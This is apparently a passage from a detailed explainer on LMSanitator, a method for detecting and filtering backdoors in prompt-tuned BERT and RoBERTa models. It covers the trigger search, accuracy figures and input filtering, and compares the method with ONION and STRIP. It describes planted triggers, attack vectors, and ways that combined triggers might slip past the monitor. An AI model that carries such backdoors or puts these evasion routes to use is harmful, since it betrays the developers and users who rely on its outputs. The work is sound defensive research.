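A suitable prompt is still hard to find because the loss is nearly flat across most possible prompts. Wei and colleagues deal with this in two ways.

One technique is to restart the search from many different prompts. The paper calls this fuzz training, after fuzz testing, in which software engineers feed a program a lot of random or semi-random input and watch for crashes. Each run has a seed number, and its prompt begins as seven consecutive rows of the model's embedding table, starting at row 70 × seed. Seed 0 uses rows 0 to 6, and seed 1 uses rows 70 to 76. Every run thus starts from the embeddings of real tokens, in a different part of the vocabulary.

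Restarting the search makes it more likely to succeed. If one run in 20 succeeds, as on RoBERTa-large before these measures, and the runs are independent, the chance that 30 runs all fail is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With 100 runs, it falls below 1%. The odds are better still if several vectors were planted, because the search can succeed by finding any of them.

Wei and colleagues use 30 runs to decide whether a model is backdoored and 1,000 to find as many attack vectors as possible. On BERT-base, the longer search takes just under three and a half hours on one consumer graphics card, or about 12 seconds per run. The seed rule picks row 70 × seed, which after about 430 runs lies beyond the end of BERT's table of about 30,000 rows. Wei and colleagues don't explain how the program picks rows after that. Presumably it returns to the start of the table or uses some other method.

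The other measure adjusts the learning rate, which sets how far the prompt moves at each step. In flat areas the gradient is tiny, so a small learning rate would leave the prompt almost where it started. A large one moves the prompt across the flat area but may overshoot the basin around a trigger. Wei and colleagues start with a large learning rate, typically 0.02 for RoBERTa. As soon as the gradient for any number in the prompt exceeds 0.005, they cut the rate to one-hundredth of its starting value (0.0002 in this case). A sudden large gradient suggests that the prompt has reached the edge of a basin, where small steps are less likely to overshoot. The rate stays low until the next run begins.

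### Avoiding vectors already found

Restarts can waste time by leading to the same attack vector again and again. One detected vector is enough to condemn a model, but a developer who wants to keep using it needs to find them all. Wei and colleagues therefore add a third term, the path loss, which is meant to steer each run away from vectors that earlier runs found. They print it as

L_P = −max_i MSE(F_tar, c_i),

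where c₁, c₂ and so on are the vectors found so far. If there are none, L_P is 0. The full loss is

L = L_D + L_div + 0.5 L_P.

The formula uses the maximum distance, but its purpose requires the minimum. To avoid repeating any earlier result, the search should move away from the nearest vector already found. Lowering the printed loss instead pushes the output further from the farthest one, which doesn't stop it from settling near another.

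When only one vector has been found, the maximum and minimum are the same and the formula works, but with two it can have the opposite of the intended effect. For example, suppose earlier runs have found A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and its opposite, B = (−1, −1, 1, 1), and the attacker has also planted C = (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Where the next run ends | Distance to A | Distance to B | Path loss as printed | Path loss with the minimum |
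|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A again | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| At C, a new vector | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

A lower loss is better, and the printed formula gives a lower loss for finding A again than for finding the new vector, while the minimum does the opposite. If the two vectors already found were orthogonal instead of opposite, the printed formula would give the same loss for finding one of them again as for finding a third vector orthogonal to both.

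This situation is likely to arise in practice. Wei and colleagues built each of their own six test vectors from four equal blocks of 1s or −1s. They describe the six as orthogonal, but at most four such vectors can be mutually orthogonal. If each vector has two blocks of each sign, as in BToP's patterns, the six form three pairs of opposites.

False candidates could also disrupt the search, because it adds every vector that passes the distance threshold to its list and filters the list only afterwards. If one run produced an extreme vector unrelated to any backdoor, that vector would often be the farthest, and with the printed formula it would dominate the path loss in every later run.

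The mistake may be only in the paper. According to the accompanying text, the path loss should rise as the output approaches a vector already found, which is how the minimum behaves. But the text's step-by-step description of the calculation also uses the maximum. The program compares the output with every known vector, without tracking gradients, to find the largest distance, then recalculates that distance with gradients so that it can affect the prompt. Wei and colleagues kept the maximum in the version published at the NDSS security conference. The minimum is worth trying when reimplementing the method from the paper.

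### The complete search

The procedure, which Wei and colleagues call PV mining, has the following steps:

1. Create an empty list of candidates and set the seed to 0.
2. Fill the soft prompt with the seven embeddings that belong to this seed, and set the learning rate to its high starting value.
3. Feed clean sentences to both copies of the model, with the prompt inserted only in the target copy.
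4. Calculate the loss, then move the prompt's numbers a short way in the direction that lowers it.
5. If any gradient exceeds 0.005, cut the learning rate to one-hundredth of its starting value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a few passes through the sentences.
7. If the loss is below the threshold, save the target copy's output vector as a candidate, along with the prompt that produced it.
8. Add 1 to the seed and go back to step 2, until the planned number of runs is complete.

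Step 7 of the printed algorithm compares the total loss with the threshold, which is −0.1 by default. As printed, this test would accept almost everything. The diversity loss for a batch of 32 is normally close to its minimum of −3.466, so the total would be below −0.1 even if the prompt had no effect. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues instead compare only the distance loss with the threshold and leave the diversity loss to the filtering stage.

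They justify this by the order in which the losses fall. In a successful run, the outputs first move away from their normal positions, then gather at one point, mostly during the last two passes. They also use this pattern to save time. They found that a run with no progress after two passes was unlikely to succeed in the next two, so they check each run before the third pass and abandon it if it hasn't converged.

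### Removing false candidates

A candidate on the list is an abnormal output, but a backdoor may not have caused it. Two filters remove the false ones.

The first check examines the prompt. The search can move the prompt's numbers far outside the range of values in the model's embedding table. Such extreme inputs can disturb the output of a clean model, but no text an attacker could type would produce them. LMSanitator therefore discards a candidate if any number in its prompt is outside that range.

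Checking that each number in the prompt is within range is a weak test of whether an input is realistic, because a prompt can pass even if the combination of numbers is nothing like any real word. Requiring the prompt to be close to real words would be stricter, but it would bring back the difficult search over words that LMSanitator is meant to avoid. Without this requirement, finding a surviving candidate doesn't prove that any real word produces the same output.

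The second filter, the agreement threshold of −3.446, removes prompts like the scrambling one in the table, which move the outputs a long way but leave them scattered. Wei and colleagues found such prompts in both clean and backdoored models. They disrupt each sentence differently, whereas a trigger moves all the outputs to the same place.

LMSanitator classifies a model as backdoored if even one vector remains after filtering, and as clean if none remains. It does not take a vote among runs or score how convincing each candidate is. More runs therefore increase the chance of finding a real attack vector, but also the chance that a false candidate passes the filter. Wei and colleagues advise using more runs for large models and fewer for small ones.

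The surviving vectors are measured outputs, not exact copies of the vectors the attacker chose. Training only brings the model's output close to the intended vector, so an entry the attacker set to 1 may come out somewhat higher or lower. The measured vector is more useful for blocking attacks because it is the one a triggered text will produce.

### Testing the parts separately

To test whether the path loss and the changing learning rate helped, Wei and colleagues removed each in turn. They planted POR backdoors in 30 RoBERTa-base models and 30 BERT-base models, then searched each model until they had found three different vectors. They counted how many runs this took and how many of those runs converged. If more than three converged, the search had found some vectors more than once.

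Without the path loss, the searches found the same vectors more often and needed more runs. The effect was greatest on BERT-base, where the full method found three different vectors in 53 runs, while the version without the path loss had found only two after 1,000. BERT-base evidently has one or two basins that attract most searches, and restarting from different words isn't enough to escape them.

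This result shows that discouraging repeats is important, but it doesn't show which formula the program used. The maximum and minimum are identical in the search for the second vector and differ only for the third. If the first two vectors were opposites, the printed formula should have made the third harder to find, which is mild evidence that the program used the minimum. If they were orthogonal, the printed formula might have worked well enough. Continuing the search to the sixth vector with each formula would give clearer evidence.

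The changing learning rate had a different effect. Removing it from the RoBERTa-base searches greatly increased the number of runs needed, but not the number that converged, because most searches found nothing rather than repeating earlier results. Wei and colleagues add that without this measure LMSanitator misses more backdoored RoBERTa-base models. On BERT-base, removing it made no clear difference, possibly because those searches already started with a learning rate four to ten times lower, so they were less likely to overshoot and had less to gain from a reduction.

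Wei and colleagues also varied the weights of the losses. A heavier path loss reduced repeats, but when it was too heavy the search had trouble converging. They recommend a weight between 0.25 and 0.5. They also changed the balance between the other two losses, keeping the sum of their weights at 2. On all four models (the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa), equal weights led to the fewest missed backdoors, although not always to the fewest false alarms. They measured missed backdoors only on POR models, so the best balance could differ for an attack whose triggered outputs are less tightly grouped or closer to normal ones.

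## How often LMSanitator tells backdoored models from clean ones

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator's short and long searches separately. They measured how often the short search, with 30 runs, distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones, and how many of the planted vectors the long search, with 1,000 runs, finds.

### The test on 960 models

For the first test, Wei and colleagues prepared a set of 240 models for each of four architectures, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. In each set, half of the models were clean and the other half had backdoors from one of four attacks, with 30 models per attack. The attacks were POR, NeuBA, BToP and POR-NER, the version of POR that targets every token.

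Each backdoored model had six triggers drawn at random from a pool of 200 computer-generated ones, half single words and half two-word phrases. To make the clean models, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the original pretrained models on six text-classification datasets, using 20 random seeds for each dataset. They searched the [CLS] vector when testing for POR and NeuBA, the [MASK] vector when testing for BToP, and the vectors of ordinary tokens when testing for POR-NER.

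LMSanitator classified 891 of the 960 models correctly, an accuracy of 92.8%. The table shows the errors.

| Model | Clean models flagged (of 120) | POR missed (of 30) | NeuBA missed (of 30) | BToP missed (of 30) | POR-NER missed (of 30) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 8 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.6% |
| BERT-large | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 93.3% |
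| BERT-base | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 97.9% |
| Total | 29 of 480 | 2 of 120 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 19 of 120 | 92.8% |

In all, LMSanitator flagged 29 of the 480 clean models (6.0%) and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones (8.3%). (These counts match the overall accuracy in the paper. One of the paper's subtotals, 93.3% for RoBERTa-base on ordinary tokens, is evidently a misprint for 98.3%.)

Of the 40 backdoored models that LMSanitator missed, 27 were RoBERTa-large. It missed 22.5% of the backdoored RoBERTa-large models, compared with 3.6% for the other three model types together. Wei and colleagues conclude that the search converges less easily on larger models. The BERT results support this only weakly, with eight misses for BERT-large and five for BERT-base. Because there are only two pairs of base and large models to compare, the high miss rate could also come from something particular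 to RoBERTa-large.

The type of attack mattered as much as the model. NeuBA and POR-NER account for 37 of the 40 misses, and POR and BToP for the other three. Some of the NeuBA backdoors may have been weak. When Wei and colleagues attacked prompt-tuned RoBERTa-large classifiers with NeuBA, the attack success rate was below 26% on three of six tasks, although it was above 98% on two others. A trigger that doesn't reliably move the output to one place is harder to find and less useful to the attacker. Wei and colleagues offer no specific explanation for the 13 POR-NER misses on RoBERTa-large.

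### Where the false alarms come from

False alarms were most common in searches on [CLS], which flagged 24 of 240 clean models, or 10%. Searches on [MASK] flagged four of 120, and searches on ordinary tokens flagged one of 120.

The false alarms may be partly due to fine-tuning, which Wei and colleagues used to make the clean models. Fine-tuning a model to classify texts tends to bring the [CLS] vectors of texts with the same label closer together. A soft prompt that pushes every sentence toward one label could then move many of the outputs far and make them similar, which is how LMSanitator recognises an attack vector. If this is the cause, untouched pretrained models should produce fewer false alarms, but Wei and colleagues don't report a separate figure for them. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, since there were no false alarms on BERT-base.

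The experiment searched each model only at the token its attack would have targeted, but a real defender doesn't know which token that is and would have to search all three kinds. If false alarms in the three searches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.900 × 0.967 × 0.992, or about 14%. The experiment's 6% false-alarm rate is therefore too low for a defender who runs all three. The extra searches might also catch a few more backdoors, but the experiment gives no figure for that.

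### Favourable conditions

Wei and colleagues found that different architectures needed different thresholds and learning rates. To choose these settings before the test, they used BToP to backdoor five additional models of each type. These shadow models were separate from the 960 test models, so the tuning didn't use the test's answers. But this method assumes that the defender can obtain a clean model of the same type and backdoor it. A developer may not be able to do this for an unfamiliar architecture, and BToP can't be applied directly to some models, such as XLNet.

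More generally, Lyu criticizes detectors that reconstruct triggers or a model's internal features for depending on architecture, as LMSanitator does.

The shadow models all had backdoors, so testing a threshold on them could reveal whether it was too strict to catch an attack, but not how many clean models it would flag. RoBERTa-base had the strictest thresholds of the four architectures and still produced the most false alarms. LMSanitator missed none of the backdoored RoBERTa-base models, so even stricter thresholds might have reduced the false alarms with few missed backdoors. Including clean models in the tuning would have been a simple way to test this.

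LMSanitator detected BToP best, as expected, since its settings were tuned on that attack. It detected POR almost as well without any tuning for it, so the settings carry over to at least one other attack.

Wei and colleagues also discarded any backdoored model whose training hadn't fully converged, and kept making new ones until they had 30 for each attack and architecture. An attacker would have reason to do the same, because a backdoor that doesn't work is useless. But some of the discarded models may have had backdoors that worked part of the time, with triggered outputs that were only loosely grouped. The 8.3% miss rate therefore applies to fully converged models with six triggers each. Detection on RoBERTa-large fell when they planted only one or two triggers.

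### What a flag means

Half of the models in the experiment had backdoors, and 440 of LMSanitator's 469 flags (94%) were correct. Backdoored models are presumably much rarer on a public hub, so a flag there would be much less reliable.

Suppose that a hub has 60,000 models and that one in 100 is backdoored. Nobody knows the true proportion, so this figure is only an illustration. With the error rates from the experiment, scanning the whole hub would give these results:

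| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Clean | 3,589 | 55,811 | 59,400 |
| Total | 4,139 | 55,861 | 60,000 |

Only 550 of the 4,139 flags, or 13%, would be correct. LMSanitator is as accurate here as in the experiment, but there are 99 times as many clean models as backdoored ones, so the 6% of clean models it flags outnumber the 92% of backdoored models it flags. The share of correct flags would be 63% if one model in ten were backdoored, and only 1.5% if one in 1,000 were. With the 14% false-alarm rate for all three searches, the share in the example would fall from 13% to between 6% and 7%.

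A negative result is more informative. Of the models that pass, about one in 1,100 would have a backdoor, compared with one in 100 before the scan. LMSanitator misses backdoors in RoBERTa-large more often, so the figure there would be about one in 400.

A developer should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate or choose another model, not as proof of an attack. Wei and colleagues suggest either discarding a flagged model or keeping it and filtering its inputs. If a source the developer trusts has a similar model, switching is sensible even when the flag is probably false, because switching takes little effort. A hub operator needs stronger evidence before removing a model or accusing its uploader. A flag is much more likely to be correct on a model with a misspelt version of a famous name than on an established model.

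A positive result from a second test with the same error rates would raise the probability of a backdoor from 13% to about 70%, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. Repeating LMSanitator's search with new starting points doesn't make the errors independent, because whatever made a clean model look suspicious the first time is still there.

A better check would be for the developer to insert each word from a large list of real words into a few clean sentences and see whether any word moves the outputs to the suspicious vector. This requires running the model but no optimisation. A match would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but finding none would prove little, since the trigger could be a phrase or a string that isn't on the list. Wei and colleagues did not include this step.

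### Finding all the vectors

For the second test, Wei and colleagues used the same 12 types of model as in their comparison with PICCOLO. They made 42 backdoored models: 12 with POR, 12 with POR-NER, 10 with BToP and 8 with NeuBA. They left out BToP on XLNet because the attack doesn't fit that architecture, and they couldn't get NeuBA to converge on three of the other types. Each model had six attack vectors, 252 in total.

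After 1,000 runs per model, LMSanitator found 239 of the 252 planted vectors, a recall of 94.8%. In the earlier comparison with PICCOLO, it found fewer than half with 20 runs per model, so the longer search makes a large difference.

Recall for individual vectors overstates how complete the protection is, because an attacker needs only one missed trigger. The 13 missing vectors could be in as many as 13 different models, in which case the search would have found all six vectors in only 29 of the 42 models. If every vector had the same independent 94.8% chance of being found, the search would find all six in about 73% of models.

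A defender can't use recall to decide when to stop, because they don't know how many vectors were planted. Wei and colleagues suggest stopping after 200 consecutive runs without a new vector. With this rule, the search would have found 228 of the 252 vectors, or 90.5%. It would have missed 24 instead of 13, so a defender relying on the filter should probably complete all 1,000 runs. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of LMSanitator that they had rebuilt to search for words. This version's recall after their longest search ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the attack and the type of trigger.

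The long search is more likely than the 30-run test to flag a clean model as backdoored. For RoBERTa-base, Wei and colleagues loosened both thresholds to find more vectors, and they ran this experiment only on backdoored models, so they did not measure false alarms. Even with the original thresholds, if 30 runs flag 6% of clean models and every run has the same small chance of a false alarm, 1,000 runs would flag about 88%. The real figure may be lower, because false alarms could be concentrated in a few unusual models, but a vector that first appears on the 700th run is still poor evidence that a model is backdoored.

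### Two models from Hugging Face

Wei and colleagues had planted all of these backdoors themselves, but they also tried the long search on two models that NeuBA's creators had published on Hugging Face. One is based on RoBERTa and the other on BERT, and each has six attack vectors. The RoBERTa model's triggers include "Kinnikuman", "practition" and several strings of punctuation. The BERT model's triggers are mathematical symbols such as ≈, ∈ and ⊗.

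The search found all six vectors in the RoBERTa model and five of the six in the BERT model. This is useful evidence because other people chose the triggers and vectors and trained the models. Both models were research demonstrations with published triggers rather than backdoored models found in use, although Wei and colleagues call this a real-world case study. The models also came from an attack that Wei and colleagues had already used in their experiments.

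They don't identify the missing vector in the BERT model. Its absence could matter a lot or hardly at all, because NeuBA's triggers vary greatly in strength, as Shen and colleagues' test of a released model showed.

### Vectors that nobody planted

The long search also found vectors that the attacker had not planted. Wei and colleagues traced these to combinations of triggers. In one model, inserting both "qt" and "pt" into a text produced an output vector that neither trigger produced alone and that closely matched one of the unexpected vectors.

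For example, suppose one trigger produces (1, 1, −1, −1) and another produces (1, −1, 1, −1). If the model averages the two when both are present, the output is (1, 0, 0, −1). The entries where the vectors agree keep their values, and the others cancel to zero. A real transformer won't average them this exactly, but Wei and colleagues describe the vector they examined as a superposition of two planted ones.

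LMSanitator's tests do not reject such a mixture. In this example, its mean squared distance from the toy sentiment classifier's clean output, (0.8, −0.6, 0.9, 0.2), is 0.66, well above the 0.1 required. The mixture is also nearly the same for every sentence, so it passes the agreement test. The soft prompt is long enough to imitate two short triggers at once. Once the search has found the planted vectors, the path loss may even push it toward mixtures, since this loss is meant to reward outputs that differ from those already on the list.

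Mixtures only occur when a model has planted vectors to mix, so they don't make the verdict on the model wrong. But because of them, the number of vectors found is not the number of triggers. Six triggers can form 15 pairs, as well as larger combinations. Mixtures can also prolong the search under the 200-run stopping rule, because the defender can't tell them from planted vectors and has to count each one as new. They are still worth keeping on the list, since an attacker can put two triggers in the same text.

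Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they searched for trigger words instead of vectors. Only 53% of the words their method flagged in backdoored models were ones the attacker had planted. They attribute most of the other words to the combined effect of training several triggers into one model.

### Running time and model size

Wei and colleagues timed both kinds of search on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The table shows their times with the approximate model sizes that Zhao and colleagues list.

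| Model | Parameters (millions) | Detection, 30 runs | Full search, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 6 min 6 s | 3 h 52 min |
| BERT-base | 110 | 7 min 3 s | 3 h 25 min |
| ERNIE-2.0-base | 110 | 6 min 18 s | 3 h 42 min |
| XLNet-base | 110 | 16 min 45 s | 9 h 18 min |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 5 min 52 s | 3 h 40 min |
| DeBERTa-base | 150 | 8 min 47 s | 5 h 31 min |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 16 min 4 s | 9 h 18 min |
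| BERT-large | 340 | 16 min 3 s | 13 h 40 min |
| ERNIE-2.0-large | 340 | 16 min 30 s | 9 h 51 min |
| XLNet-large | 340 | 43 min 51 s | 24 h 22 min |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 15 min 51 s | 11 h 12 min |
| DeBERTa-large | 400 | 15 min 1 s | 13 h 54 min |

Detection takes less than 17 minutes for every model except XLNet-large, so a developer could run it on each download. The full search takes between three and a half hours and a day, but a developer only needs it for a flagged model they still want to use. These times appear to cover only one kind of token, so checking [CLS], [MASK] and ordinary tokens would take about three times as long.

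The time needed to check a model depends more on its number of layers than on its number of parameters. ALBERT-large has only 17 million parameters but takes as long to check as BERT-large, which has 20 times as many. Both have 24 layers, and each step of the search runs forward and backward through all of them.

All of these models are small by current standards. The largest has about 400 million parameters, while the smallest version of a language model that Wei and colleagues mentioned in 2023 had 7 billion. They didn't measure how long a search would take at that size, or how often it would succeed. Because the miss rate on RoBERTa-large was high, the 92.8% accuracy may not hold for much larger models.

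## Blocking triggers while the model is in use

A developer who wants to keep a flagged model can use the recovered vectors to filter its inputs. LMSanitator deletes the trigger from the incoming text, which Wei and colleagues call backdoor removal, but the backdoor stays in the weights. It will still work if someone runs the model without the filter, or if an attacker uses a trigger whose vector the search missed.

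Wei and colleagues leave the weights unchanged because repairing them separately for each task would lose the advantage of sharing one frozen model.

### Matching signs

The filter has to recognise an attack vector while the system is running. The simplest way is to send each text through the original pretrained model, compare the output vector with the recovered attack vectors, and then send the text through the prompt-tuned system to get a label. This runs every text through the transformer twice, so Wei and colleagues instead read the output vector inside the prompt-tuned system, just before it reaches the classifier. The soft prompt changes this vector a little, but the weights are frozen, so a text containing a trigger still produces something close to the attack vector.

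The comparison uses only the signs of the numbers. Before deployment, the developer reduces each recovered vector to a list of pluses and minuses. For each incoming text, the monitor counts

N = the number of entries n for which sign(F_n) = sign(v_n),

where F is the current output vector and v is a recovered one. If N exceeds 0.8d for any recovered vector, the monitor raises an alarm. This takes at least 615 matching signs when d = 768, and at least 820 when d = 1,024.

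Suppose d = 4 and the search recovered the vector (0.9, 1.1, −0.7, −1.2), whose signs are (+, +, −, −). The clean text in the toy sentiment classifier had the output vector (0.8, −0.6, 0.9, 0.2), whose signs match in only one place. A triggered text might produce (0.5, 0.7, −1.3, −0.4), whose signs match in all four places, although none of its entries is very close to the recovered value. The test therefore still works if a soft prompt changes the sizes of the entries but not their signs.

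Wei and colleagues timed both designs on 1,000 texts, processed one at a time. Running the transformer twice roughly doubled the time on all four models. The built-in monitor added between 7% and 20%, with the largest increase on RoBERTa-large. On BERT-base, the time rose from 8.4 seconds to 16.8 with two runs and to 9.3 with the built-in monitor.

### Deleting the trigger

An alarm doesn't show which word is the trigger. LMSanitator finds it by trial deletion:

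1. Place a window one word long at the start of the text.
2. Delete the word in the window and run the shortened text through the model. If the task has two input texts, delete the word from the other one as well.
3. If the alarm stops, return the label for the shortened text.
4. Otherwise, put the word back, move the window along by one word and try again.
5. If no single word works, repeat the process with a window of two words, then three, up to a set maximum.

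When a 20-word sentence contains a one-word trigger, the first pass through the model raises the alarm. The search then needs one deletion if the trigger is the first word and 20 if it is the last, so the total ranges from 2 to 21 passes and averages 11.5 over all positions. If the trigger is a two-word phrase and both words must be deleted, the search tries all 20 single words and up to 19 pairs, for at most 40 passes in total. A clean text that raises no alarm takes one pass. On BERT-base, a monitored pass takes about nine milliseconds, so 21 passes take about a fifth of a second.

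When this works, the system still gives the text its correct label, so a spam filter can catch a spam email that contains a trigger. But the search ends at the first deletion after which the text is no longer flagged, even if the deleted word was not the trigger. If a triggered text matches a recovered vector in 81% of places, deleting an ordinary word might lower this to 79%, and the model would then classify a text that still contains the trigger.

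Two different triggers in one text could be harder to remove. If they are far apart, no short window covers both, and after one is deleted the alarm stays on because of the other. Wei and colleagues' published algorithm returns nothing for a text that still raises the alarm after the longest window is tried, so a developer would need to add a rule, such as rejecting the text.

Two triggers might also avoid the alarm. When the output is the average of two orthogonal planted vectors, as in the earlier mixture example, half of its entries keep their signs and the rest are near zero, where a small disturbance can change the sign. If about half of those near-zero entries match each planted vector, the output agrees with each vector in about 75% of places, which is below the threshold. Having the mixture on the list would help only if its near-zero entries had much the same signs each time. Wei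 and colleagues inserted one trigger per text, so their experiments don't show how well the filter works against two.

### False alarms on clean text

Wei and colleagues argue that clean text will almost never raise the alarm. The attacker chose the vectors without knowing the task or the soft prompt, so they assume that each sign of a clean output vector has a 50% chance of matching, like a coin toss. For d = 768, the number of matches then has

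mean = 768 × 0.5 = 384

standard deviation = √(768 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 13.9.

The threshold is 614.4 matches, 230.4 (or 16.6 standard deviations) above the mean. Wei and colleagues calculate that the chance of a false alarm is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

Wei and colleagues' measurements contradict the coin-toss assumption. If it were true, nearly all clean texts would match in 45% to 55% of places. They report match rates typically below 70%, a much higher ceiling. A text at 70% has about 538 matches, 11 standard deviations above the mean, which should never happen by chance. The signs therefore can't be both random and independent. They probably depend on one another, because a text's topic or label can shift many entries of the output vector together.

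Dependence between the signs can make false alarms much more likely, even if the average match rate stays at 50%. As an extreme example, suppose the 768 entries fell into 20 equal groups, and the signs in each group either all matched or all failed to match. This would be like tossing 20 coins instead of 768. The alarm would need at least 17 of the 20 groups to match, which has a probability of 0.13%, or about one in 800.

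Wei and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows which signs clean outputs usually have and designs the vector to resemble them. They found that this could raise the chance of a match to at most 0.75 per entry. The number of matches then has a mean of 576 and a standard deviation of 12, so the threshold is only 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, and they put the chance of a false alarm at 0.05%. This calculation is less optimistic, but it still treats the entries as independent.

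The measured false-alarm rate is better evidence than either formula. Wei and colleagues examined four combinations of task, attack and model in detail and found no false alarms on clean text. Three of the four used RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 277 test examples. Zero false alarms in 277 examples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The fourth used Yelp restaurant reviews, and zero false alarms in its 2,000 test examples would lower the limit to about 0.15%. These results support a low rate, but not one as low as 10⁻⁶⁶. A false alarm also does limited harm, because the filter deletes a word or two and still returns a label.

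### Results on 72 systems

Wei and colleagues tested the filter on all 72 combinations of three attacks, four models and six text-classification tasks, averaging three runs of each. They used P-tuning for the BToP attacks and P-tuning v2 for NeuBA and POR. Each model had six triggers, which the researchers inserted one at a time. They counted the attack on a text as successful if any of the six led to a wrong label.

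With the filter in place, ASR was below 5% in 50 of the 72 combinations and below 1% in 40. The table breaks these results down by attack, with 24 combinations for each.

| Attack | Average ASR without the filter | Average ASR with the filter | Below 1% | Below 5% | Above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | 97.6% | 1.3% | 22 | 23 | 1 |
| NeuBA | 72.0% | 8.7% | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| POR | 81.7% | 2.5% | 15 | 20 | 1 |

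ASR stayed above 15% in five cases:

| Attack and model | Task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA on BERT-base | Yelp star ratings | 81.0% | 37.1% |
| BToP on RoBERTa-large | Enron spam | 76.3% | 26.7% |
| NeuBA on BERT-base | AG News topics | 99.9% | 23.9% |
| POR on RoBERTa-large | Yelp star ratings | 86.7% | 23.6% |
| NeuBA on BERT-large | Yelp star ratings | 82.6% | 17.7% |

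Wei and colleagues suspect that NeuBA also ties some clean sentences to attack vectors, so that adding a trigger to one of them produces a vector the monitor isn't set up to detect. They found that triggered texts usually match in more than 90% of places, but in some cases, such as POR on the Yelp ratings, the match rates vary widely and some fall below the threshold. They say that when triggered and clean match rates overlap completely, the attack has failed and no defence is needed. That fits NeuBA on BERT-large for RTE, where ASR was 11.1% without the filter and 9.7% with it. But their argument doesn't apply to the five cases above, where the triggers clearly worked.

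They also say that the filter works better with P-tuning than with P-tuning v2 because P-tuning adds fewer parameters. This is plausible, but they used P-tuning only with BToP and P-tuning v2 only with the other two attacks, so the difference could just as well come from the attacks.

When the search had missed a planted vector, Wei and colleagues added it to the monitor's list by hand, which made all these results look better. They argue this is fair because an attacker doesn't know which vectors the defender has found. But an attacker can find out by trying the triggers on the finished system, and the experiment's definition of success assumes the attacker can try all six. The 72 results therefore measure how well the monitor works with a complete list, which a real developer can't be sure of having.

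Wei and colleagues separately tested the filter on named entity recognition, using POR-NER. On the CoNLL04 dataset, the filter reduced ASR from between 70% and 86% to below 1% on all four models. It did less well on OntoNotes 5.0, a larger dataset with more kinds of entity. ASR fell from about 51% to between 14% and 15% on both BERT models, but this understates the remaining damage. On BERT-large, a trigger lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of entities a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct, by 86 points without the filter and 62 points with it. Wei and colleagues suspect that the trigger disturbed the outputs without bringing them close enough to the attack vector for the filter to detect it.

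### Looking for words that don't fit

Some filters don't need recovered vectors, so a developer can use them without searching the model first. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that don't fit the sentence. They rely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A stray "cf" in the middle of a film review raises it sharply. As *MSDT* (2022) describes the method, each word's suspicion score is

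f_i = p₀ − p_i,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i is its perplexity without word i. The language model used is GPT-2, separate from the model under protection. Suppose a review has a perplexity of 250. If deleting "cf" lowers it to 90, "cf" scores 160. If deleting "film" raises it to 270, "film" scores −20. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold.

A lower threshold deletes more triggers but also more harmless words. *MSDT* gives a range of −100 to 0, while *WeDef* (2022) tunes the threshold on labelled examples set aside from the rest. Xu and colleagues use a simpler version that deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity at all, which is the same as a threshold of 0.

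Wei and colleagues compared this simpler version with LMSanitator on the four combinations for which they had examined false alarms. All figures are percentages.

| Task, attack and model | Accuracy: no filter | Accuracy: LMSanitator | Accuracy: ONION | ASR: no filter | ASR: LMSanitator | ASR: ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, BToP, RoBERTa-base | 62.9 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 35.7 |
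| RTE, NeuBA, BERT-large | 71.1 | 71.6 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| RTE, POR, RoBERTa-base | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.9 | 99.0 | 8.4 | 36.1 |
| Yelp, POR, RoBERTa-large | 63.6 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 23.6 | 66.3 |

LMSanitator had a lower ASR in every case, though only slightly lower for the NeuBA attack, which hardly worked even without a defense. It lowered accuracy on clean text by an average of 0.075 percentage points, which Wei and colleagues attributed to experimental error, while ONION lowered it by 2.2 points. LMSanitator had the advantage of the hand-completed list, and a tuned threshold might have helped ONION. But the triggers were meaningless letter pairs, the kind ONION is best at finding. An attacker can choose a trigger that reads naturally, which ONION would have difficulty detecting.

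ONION's results also depend heavily on the kind of text. Kim and colleagues tested it against POR, NeuBA and BadPre on RoBERTa models with frozen weights, using three ways of adding a small number of trainable weights. ASR with ONION was 13% to 30% on AG News and 31% to 82% on tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language. Accuracy on clean tweets fell by 13 to 21 points. Tweets contain a lot of slang and odd spelling, so ONION probably deleted many words that the classifier needed.

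ONION also takes a lot of computation. For a 20-word text, it runs GPT-2 21 times, once on the whole text and once for each deletion. It does this for clean texts too, whereas LMSanitator only starts deleting words after an alarm.

### Testing how steady the prediction is

STRIP and RAP alter the input text and check whether the prediction changes. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) explains that STRIP makes several copies of an input, alters each one differently, and measures the entropy of the model's outputs. If a trigger controls the label, changing other words should make little difference, so the entropy is low. In a simplified version that only counts labels, the model might label six altered copies of a clean review positive and four negative, which gives an entropy of 0.67. If it labels all ten altered copies of a triggered review negative, the entropy is 0.

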